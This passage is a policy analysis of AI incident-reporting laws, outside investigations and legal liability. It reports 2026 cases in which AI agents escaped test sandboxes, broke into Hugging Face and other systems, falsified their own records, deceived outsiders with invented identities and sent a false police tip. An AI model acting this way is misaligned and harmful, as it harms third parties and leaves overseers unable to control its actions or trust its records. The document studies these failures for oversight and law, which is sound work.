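A reporting law has to specify who must report, which events count, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts, who receives the report and what the public learns. These choices depend on one another. For example, a 24-hour deadline achieves little if the law covers only events that almost never happen. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California passed one, SB 53, that September.

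| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Mostly from 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Developers of frontier models | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
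| Which events | Critical safety incidents | The same | The same | Serious incidents |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | "Without undue delay". Under the Code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule for imminent danger |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |

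The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model trained with fewer is exempt even if it can complete a whole intrusion. *California SB 53* (2025) encourages developers to report incidents involving exempt models but does not require them to.

Under these laws, only the developer has to report, not an outside tester such as AISI or Irregular. But SB 53 covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier model, so a developer may have to report what its model did in someone else's test.

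The reports can be very short. On California's form, a developer enters the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and indicates whether it was using the model internally. The developer could complete the form without explaining how its sandbox failed or what warnings its staff had seen.

The public will learn even less, because California and New York both exempt the reports from their public-records laws. Officials can pass individual reports to other parts of government. For the public, each state will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. These annual summaries will contain little information if few real events meet the definition.

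### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), or theft or alteration of them, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
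- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" on its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The law therefore covers autonomous intrusions only if they could cause harm on this scale.

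The attack on Hugging Face caused no deaths or injuries and only limited financial losses, so only the fourth kind could apply. One of its conditions is deception. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, because they got around restrictions and then tried to pass a test with stolen information. However, an agent that uses every available means to solve a task is not necessarily deceiving anyone. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that some agents had falsified their own records, which makes deception easier to argue, though only a small share of transcripts showed clear signs of it.

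The attack also arguably took place outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit particular flaws, not whether they would deceive their developer or attack a third party.

Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet. OpenAI could argue that limited damage to one company is weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. An official could reply that hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company without human direction is strong evidence of such a risk. But the official would probably need details of the incident to make this argument, and a reporting law is supposed to provide those details.

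Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls the veto a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The definition fits deception of outsiders even less well. In AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5 invented several identities to deceive a volunteer programmer, but the fourth kind of incident covers only deception of the developer. An agent could therefore deceive any number of outsiders without triggering a report if the harm stayed below the other thresholds.

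Most criminal misuse also falls outside the definition. In 2025, an extortionist used Claude against at least 17 organisations. The extortionist directed the agent, so the attack did not clearly lack human oversight, and the ransom demands came to far less than $1 billion. State law would not have required Anthropic to report a case like this.

### Did the EU duty apply?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. An event qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes, which Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting* lists:

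- death or serious damage to health;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious damage to property or the environment.

A break-in is not on the list, so it counts only if it leads to one of these outcomes. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the think tank CEPA, therefore doubt that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. European Commission guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding.

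In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) reach the opposite conclusion. They consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite this article in support of their own doubts, and both pairs see a weakness in the law, so the two sides may be closer than their conclusions suggest.

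There are at least two arguments that the attack did qualify. The first relies on the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. The Code sets a deadline specifically for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which would make little sense if such breaches were not reportable. The second relies on the Act's own list. The agents used login credentials belonging to 14 people and downloaded private code. A regulator might treat this as a violation of data protection, a fundamental right in the EU, or as damage to property, though it would have to show that the damage was serious.

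It is also disputed whether the duty to report covers unreleased models. The question matters for the Hugging Face incident, in which most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, the duty begins only when a developer puts a model on the EU market. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that models they keep in-house may still fall under the Act.

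OpenAI would have trouble relying fully on the exclusion, because the remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 shortly before the attack. If an unreleased model had acted alone, the argument against a duty to report would have been much stronger, even if the harm to the victim had been the same.

On balance, the Act's wording supports the doubt that such an attack must be reported, but the guidelines and the Code favour reporting. A developer that signed the Code would be unwise not to report a similar attack, though a non-signatory would have a better legal case for staying silent.

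### When the clock starts

If all these laws had covered the events leading up to the attack, the deadlines would depend heavily on the date from which they were counted. The table shows the deadlines counted from four dates in OpenAI's timeline. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

| Clock starts | What OpenAI knew | 72 hours end | 5 days end | 15 days end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
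| 27 June | An alert had led staff to unexpected activity in a test | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 6 July | Agents had taken over the internal package store | 9 July | 11 July | 21 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

Cutting the reporting limit from 15 days to 72 hours makes the deadline 12 days earlier, while starting the clock on 27 June instead of 19 July makes it 22 days earlier. If the clock starts on 19 July, even an immediate report comes six days after the attack ended.

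The length of the reporting period matters more when the period starts early. If it had started on 27 June, a report due within 72 hours would have been due 11 days before the attack began on 11 July, while one due within 15 days would have been due on the attack's second day. For a report to be due before the attack, a 15-day period would have had to start by 25 June, the day before the agents took over the store, but a 72-hour period could have started as late as 7 July.

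Under SB 53, the reporting period begins when a developer discovers "the critical safety incident", so a company that does not yet understand an alert can argue that it has not discovered an incident. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves less room for this argument because the period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only definite incidents, before legislative leaders won the stricter version.

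But New York's clock would not have started on 27 June either. It starts only when the developer has reason to believe that a *critical safety incident* has happened, and on that date the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face or caused harm on the scale the law requires. This definition limits how early the clock can start, so to get a warning before an attack, lawmakers would have to make the earlier loss of control reportable by itself.

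An early report would also have helped only if someone acted on it. OpenAI's staff had the facts on 27 June and let the test continue. An outside official with only a short summary might have done no better. But writing that summary might have led a senior manager to look at the message board before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that the agents were its own, and told the public the next day. These disclosures would have met every deadline counted from 19 July. OpenAI also notified the AI Office. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. A company that chooses to report can therefore still leave out information that officials need.

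OpenAI was slower to go public about another case. In the spring, its agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, but its leaders had known for weeks. The Commission then said it had received an incident report, but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

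It is unclear whether the law required the wiki report, since nobody has shown measurable harm. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article on a training company's website, suggests that relying on a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad when OpenAI had just promised to disclose more. Hennis also notes that the Code of Practice makes reporting easier by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

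OpenAI did not file a formal report on a third case, the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, and that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI formally reported one incident but not another, and the public has no clear standard for judging either decision.

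In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and did so by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Both accounts come from Fischer and Presta.

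*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of several smaller cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months.

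The total delay has two parts:

total delay = time until the developer notices + time until it tells someone

A legal deadline usually shortens only the second part. A 72-hour limit counted from discovery would have brought forward the Medicare notice by nearly four weeks. It would have done little about the false police tip, where most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed, or about the first Anthropic break-ins, which the company found only when it searched old transcripts. In such cases, a duty to monitor agents or search their records regularly would help more than a shorter deadline.

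### What victims have to report

Victims often have their own reporting duties under laws written for ordinary cyberattacks. These laws do not depend on whether an AI agent was involved, so they can cover an intrusion that the AI laws do not.

The EU's main law of this kind is NIS2, a cybersecurity directive for medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. A victim must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. An incident counts as significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss. National governments had to put NIS2 into their own laws by October 2024, but many missed the deadline.

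The closest US equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires critical infrastructure operators to report a substantial incident to CISA, the US cyber defence agency, within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These requirements do not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and later postponed the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

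Other US rules depend on who suffers the harm. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states also require companies to notify people after certain breaches of personal data. These rules apply to AI developers too, but a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system may have lost no data and suffered no material loss.

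| | Laws for victims | Laws for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Disruption, financial loss or exposed data | A listed kind of harm or, in the US states, some kinds of deception |
| What the reporter usually knows | Which systems the intruder entered | What the agent was told, and what it did |
| What the reporter may not know | Who sent the agent, and why | The full damage to the victim |

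Neither kind of law can fully replace the other. Hugging Face could describe the intrusion on 16 July, but only OpenAI could explain that it had started in a test. Laws that require victims to report also fail when the victim notices nothing, as happened with the two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July. Such victims can report only after the developer contacts them. This is a good reason to require developers to tell victims as well as regulators.

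### Should near misses count?

A near miss is an event that could have led to an incident but did not. The Code of Practice already tells developers to consider near misses when they review their risks, according to Hennis, although its reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents.

US agencies have gone further, but only in voluntary guidance. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and CISA published practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test agents. Hoefer reports that the agencies define a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody told the agent to take and that undermines its operator's limits or oversight, even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" falls short of a control incident but creates an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

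The takeover of OpenAI's package store on 26 June, two weeks before any agent reached Hugging Face, would probably have been a full control incident under this guidance. The guidance excludes cases caused mainly by an outsider's instructions, so it separates an agent's overreach from misuse more clearly than the state laws do.

That month the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. But Merken and Scarcella had found in September that no federal system generally required companies to report dangerous AI behaviour. Saxena (2026) noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, including one with reporting duties, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

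A House bill from June, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days from discovery to inform the Commerce Department. It could cover attempts to evade control, gain unauthorised access or resist shutdown, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026). Counted from 27 June, the seven days would have ended on 4 July, a week before the attack. Whether a report would have been due before the attack is a better test of the bill than the length of its deadline, which is more than twice as long as New York's.

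GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants developers to preserve specified records and to make it easier to tell whose agent did what. Arnold and Llerena would require reports on events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as cyber, or reveal failures of safety and security. They argue that a law can cover more events if each report is brief.

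California may revise its own approach. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

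Wider reporting could send officials too many reports. In OpenAI's simulated office work, GPT-6 Astra tried to get around a barrier in 19% of runs. If each attempt counted as a near miss, 10,000 such runs would produce about 1,900 reports, and an important one could easily go unread. A narrower rule could require a report only when an agent reaches a system outside its sandbox or takes control of part of the sandbox. This rule would have covered the warnings at OpenAI in May and June, but not every failed attempt in a simulation. Developers could report minor cases together every few months, an approach Arnold and Llerena favour for many events.

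Companies also have legal reasons to resist reporting. Hoefer notes that a candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Exempting reports from public-records laws does not fully solve this, because an opponent in court may still be able to demand the company's own documents. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly. The protection would need limits, or a company could use an early report to escape responsibility for reckless testing.

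A duty to report can also discourage companies from searching their records as Anthropic did, because a company that finds nothing has nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar problem with risk assessments, which companies may skip or do badly if only an assessment triggers a report. They suggest minimum requirements to prevent this. For intrusions, these could specify which records developers must search and how often.

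Early deadlines could also distract staff who are still trying to stop an agent. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first, with details after the emergency. NIS2 already works roughly this way, with a warning due within 24 hours and a final report much later.

Wider reporting duties for frontier developers would still not cover many agents built on open-weight models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one device to another. The original developer cannot see what a downloaded copy does, and the person running it may have no duty to report. Matias and Zhang therefore call for independent incident reporting. SB 53 goes partway by letting members of the public report incidents to California's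 emergency office, but it does not require the office to review the reports.

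## Who investigates an incident, and how independently?

The organisations responsible for the break-ins of 2026 have done most of the investigating themselves. Anthropic searched its own records, AISI reported on its own exercise, and OpenAI examined its agents' attack on Hugging Face. These organisations know their systems best, but they have reasons to judge themselves leniently. Anthropic concluded in July that its incidents were mainly operational failures, then withdrew that conclusion in September.

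In the best-documented outside inquiry, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August.

### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. OpenAI chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The chosen period excluded the agents' first message boards in May and their attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

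The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

The investigators could explain what the agents did, but they could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

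METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth of them to analyse the evidence. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI let the investigators describe the scope and terms of the inquiry, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. It removed some details of how it had trained and used its research model. It also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in their private report to the company. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report.

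OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims, so their work does not confirm OpenAI's account as a whole.

### Too much text for three people

The evidence consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, they would contain about 2.7 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 90 years of full-time work to read them. AI agents running at the highest speed OpenAI allowed the investigators could in principle process them within ten minutes.

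The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The reading agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a plainly malicious act without making clear that the act was deceptive. When the investigators had another agent review the case, it suggested that the third agent's description might have been too harsh.

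METR found no instance of these agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. One investigator wrote, in a post archived by the newsletter The Code, that the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage by its AI assistants. The investigator also expected such incidents to become harder to understand.

Investigators could reduce this problem by repeating the analysis with another developer's model, which would be less likely to make the same errors as Sol. OpenAI might not want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

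The findings also depended on which transcripts OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators didn't discover how much effort the agents had put into falsifying their records until the second-to-last day. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, the public might not have learned about this from the inquiry.

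To check how complete the final set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of this size gives only a rough figure. If they had found 92 of the 100, for example, the true share could be from about 85% to 96%.

The agents could also have altered some of the evidence. By 19 July agents had administrator permissions on the servers that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the messages the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

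### Was the inquiry independent?

Some critics argued that the report was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, had to agree to the questions, supplied the evidence and could remove details from the report. It could also decline to invite the same people after the next incident, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

METR acknowledged in the report that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It wrote that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but said it stood by its conclusions. It also argued that bringing in outsiders early was very valuable and that OpenAI had been forthcoming with data and answers.

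The report doesn't read like a company's defence. The investigators wrote that hundreds of agents had knowingly joined an attack outside their task, and they disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. If they had refused the terms, the public would have had only OpenAI's version. The critics have a stronger case about the scope. The investigators had considerable freedom to report what they found but little say in what they examined, and the excluded questions included those most likely to embarrass OpenAI's management.

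Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI in a published letter when its board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and what part the committee had played in overseeing the investigation. The METR inquiry could not have answered these basic questions about who was in charge.

### METR's plan for fuller investigations

METR had set out a more ambitious plan in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents routinely and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work. In a root-cause investigation, investigators would try to identify what in a model's training led to the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would remove that cause.

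The inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this plan:

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
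| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, as the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Ideally, retraining with parts of the data removed, to see what changes | None, for the same reason |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

The most serious gap is probably that METR could not run the model. Investigators who can run a model can replay an incident, as Anthropic did when it found that its own research model had probably stopped attacking by luck. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted its research model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution against another attack, but it also prevented the most informative experiments.

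METR based its case for routine investigations partly on its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The incidents included sandbox escapes, invented results and attempts to cover up evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR non-public information for the report. The incidents show that such behaviour occurred at more than one company, but their number doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because it depends on what the companies recorded and shared.

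At $400,000 in computing credits each, in-depth investigations of all 44 such cases would cost $17.6 million, more than the annual budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre. The cost would be lower in practice because most incidents involve far less text than the Hugging Face attack, but METR's plan to reserve deep investigations for the worst cases still makes sense.

Two later METR projects at Anthropic, neither of which investigated an incident, show how much the terms of outside scrutiny vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. From METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR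 had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence was missing. That disclosure is an important protection, but readers must still take such conclusions largely on trust.

### The comparison with air accidents

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents under a legal mandate, so it does not need an invitation from the airline or the manufacturer. It differs from the inquiry at OpenAI on four points:

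| | NTSB | Inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to enter | May enter an accident site and inspect related records and facilities | Entered by agreement with OpenAI |
| Control of evidence | Takes charge of wreckage and flight recorders, and can issue subpoenas | Relied on OpenAI to select and supply data |
| Freedom to publish | Decides what its reports contain, within legal limits on confidential material | Had to let OpenAI remove non-public information |
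| Separation from blame | Finds causes, not legal liability, and its reports are not admissible in damages suits | Assigned no blame, but had no similar legal protection |

Aircraft makers supply engineers to NTSB investigations because they know their machines best, just as OpenAI's researchers helped METR understand the data. But the NTSB directs the work and writes the conclusions. US law also allows it to disclose trade secrets when public safety requires it, generally after the company has had a chance to comment. A similar rule for AI would let an official, rather than the developer, decide whether a technical detail has to stay secret.

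An investigation can examine a company's mistakes without assigning blame. Air accident investigators routinely examine an airline's training, maintenance and management as possible causes of a crash, but leave courts and regulators to decide who must pay or face punishment. The OpenAI inquiry avoided assigning blame partly by leaving out the company's decisions, including the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. An AI investigator modelled on the NTSB would treat that decision as a possible cause.

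The NTSB cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but it can press for them in public. After a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB (2026) issued 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations. Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026) reports that the chair, Jennifer Homendy, then told a Senate committee that a bill stalled in the House would have prevented the accident had it been law. METR can also make recommendations, but it risks losing access if it offends the companies it depends on.

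One weakness of the aviation model is that it is slow. Major crash investigations often take a year or more, while METR published its report four weeks after its first visit. If agents keep improving at the pace AISI estimated in February, a final report that took a year would describe agents far behind those available when it was published. The NTSB partly solves this by publishing preliminary facts within weeks. METR likewise suggests that narrow early inquiries could establish basic facts while a fuller one continues.

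### Proposals for a permanent investigator

Members of the US Congress have proposed permanent bodies for this work. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a federal board that would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Such a board could examine the company conduct that METR had to leave out. In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

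Either board would need legal power to obtain evidence and protection from political interference. The United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major intrusions, but the board could not compel companies to cooperate. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks.

Congress can also investigate. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats signalled in December that they planned to do so and to push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas, and commenters on *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* discuss using one to question METR despite its confidentiality agreements. Such questioning could reveal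 facts that a developer had removed from a report. But a hearing is a poor substitute for technical investigators, who need to run the models and read the records.

In Europe, the AI Office can demand information from a developer after an incident, but GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends requiring such investigations for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Such a rule could have brought in outside investigators after the takeover of OpenAI's package store on 26 June and before the attack on Hugging Face, if OpenAI had reported the takeover promptly and it had qualified as serious enough.

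## What consequences can a company face when its agent breaks in?

A person who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would almost certainly face criminal charges (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). OpenAI had faced none by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Hacking laws punish people who mean to break in, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic meant to. In early December, the European Commission was still assessing both companies' answers to its questions.

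### What a US prosecutor would have to prove

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its most relevant offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what an authorisation allows, and obtaining information. Johnson quotes Justice Department guidance that also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised "at the time of the defendant's conduct".

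It would be easy to prove that OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. But nobody at OpenAI told them to go there, and the company did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended. The CFAA's offence of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional access, so careless testing is not enough for a charge.

According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. This would matter a great deal if they were employees, because US federal courts generally hold a company responsible for crimes that its staff commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made this comparison at a Senate hearing in late September. He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident, the result "would read like a criminal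 indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Ohm's comparison is a good argument for changing the law, but it also shows why current law does not fit. An AI model is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime, so there is no employee's crime for a court to attribute to the company. A court would have to take the large step of treating the model's written reasoning as the company's own state of mind.

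In the recent case *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a court considered whether an AI agent that helps someone use a website gains unauthorised access to it. The court held that, on the facts of the case, the user accesses the website and the AI tool does not (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) says in its headline that an agent can't violate hacking law, but its user might. When a developer tests its own agent, the developer is also the user, so under this reasoning OpenAI could be the party that accessed Hugging Face. A prosecutor would still have to prove intent. Ropes & Gray add that the outcome may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the outside server.

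Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that other legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden.

### Can a company still say that it did not know?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, told Johnson that only the first company whose agent broke out could defend itself by saying it had not known this could happen. After a second, third or fourth case, he said, "we can't say that anymore".

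OpenAI's defence may be weaker than this suggests, because it restarted its cyber tests on 7 July knowing that agents had already taken over its package store.

But knowing that agents might break in somewhere is different from knowing that they are breaking in. The law can punish a driver who knowingly takes a car with failing brakes onto the road for recklessness, even if the driver meant no harm, but the CFAA has no offence of reckless access. US courts do treat wilful blindness as knowledge, which means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirming it. OpenAI's staff did look into the alert on 27 June but misjudged it, which is not wilful blindness.

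Kajunju's argument is therefore more useful in a civil case, where a plaintiff usually only has to show that the company should have foreseen the harm.

### Other routes in the United States

| Route | What it depends on | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Whether an unauthorised intrusion by an agent is an unfair or deceptive business practice | An option under discussion in October |
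| Negligence claim | Whether the company failed to guard against foreseeable harm | Hugging Face had chosen not to sue by late September |
| State law | Whether the developer broke a duty under an AI or consumer-protection law | California's attorney general had begun an inquiry by mid-October |
| Bill by Senators Hawley and Murphy | Would extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators" | Introduced by mid-October |
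| AI Kill Switch Act | Would require developers to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models | Introduced in the House in late July |

The FTC can act against practices that cause consumers substantial injury if consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury and no benefit outweighs it. OpenAI could argue that the 14 users could reasonably have avoided the injury, since the agents found their login credentials in a public dataset. A first violation of this general rule usually leads to an order instead of a fine, and the FTC can seek fines if the company then breaks the order. The lack of an initial fine may not matter much, because FTC orders on data security have often required years of outside assessments, and such an order could apply directly to how a developer isolates its tests.

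A negligence claim would require the victim to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. US judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

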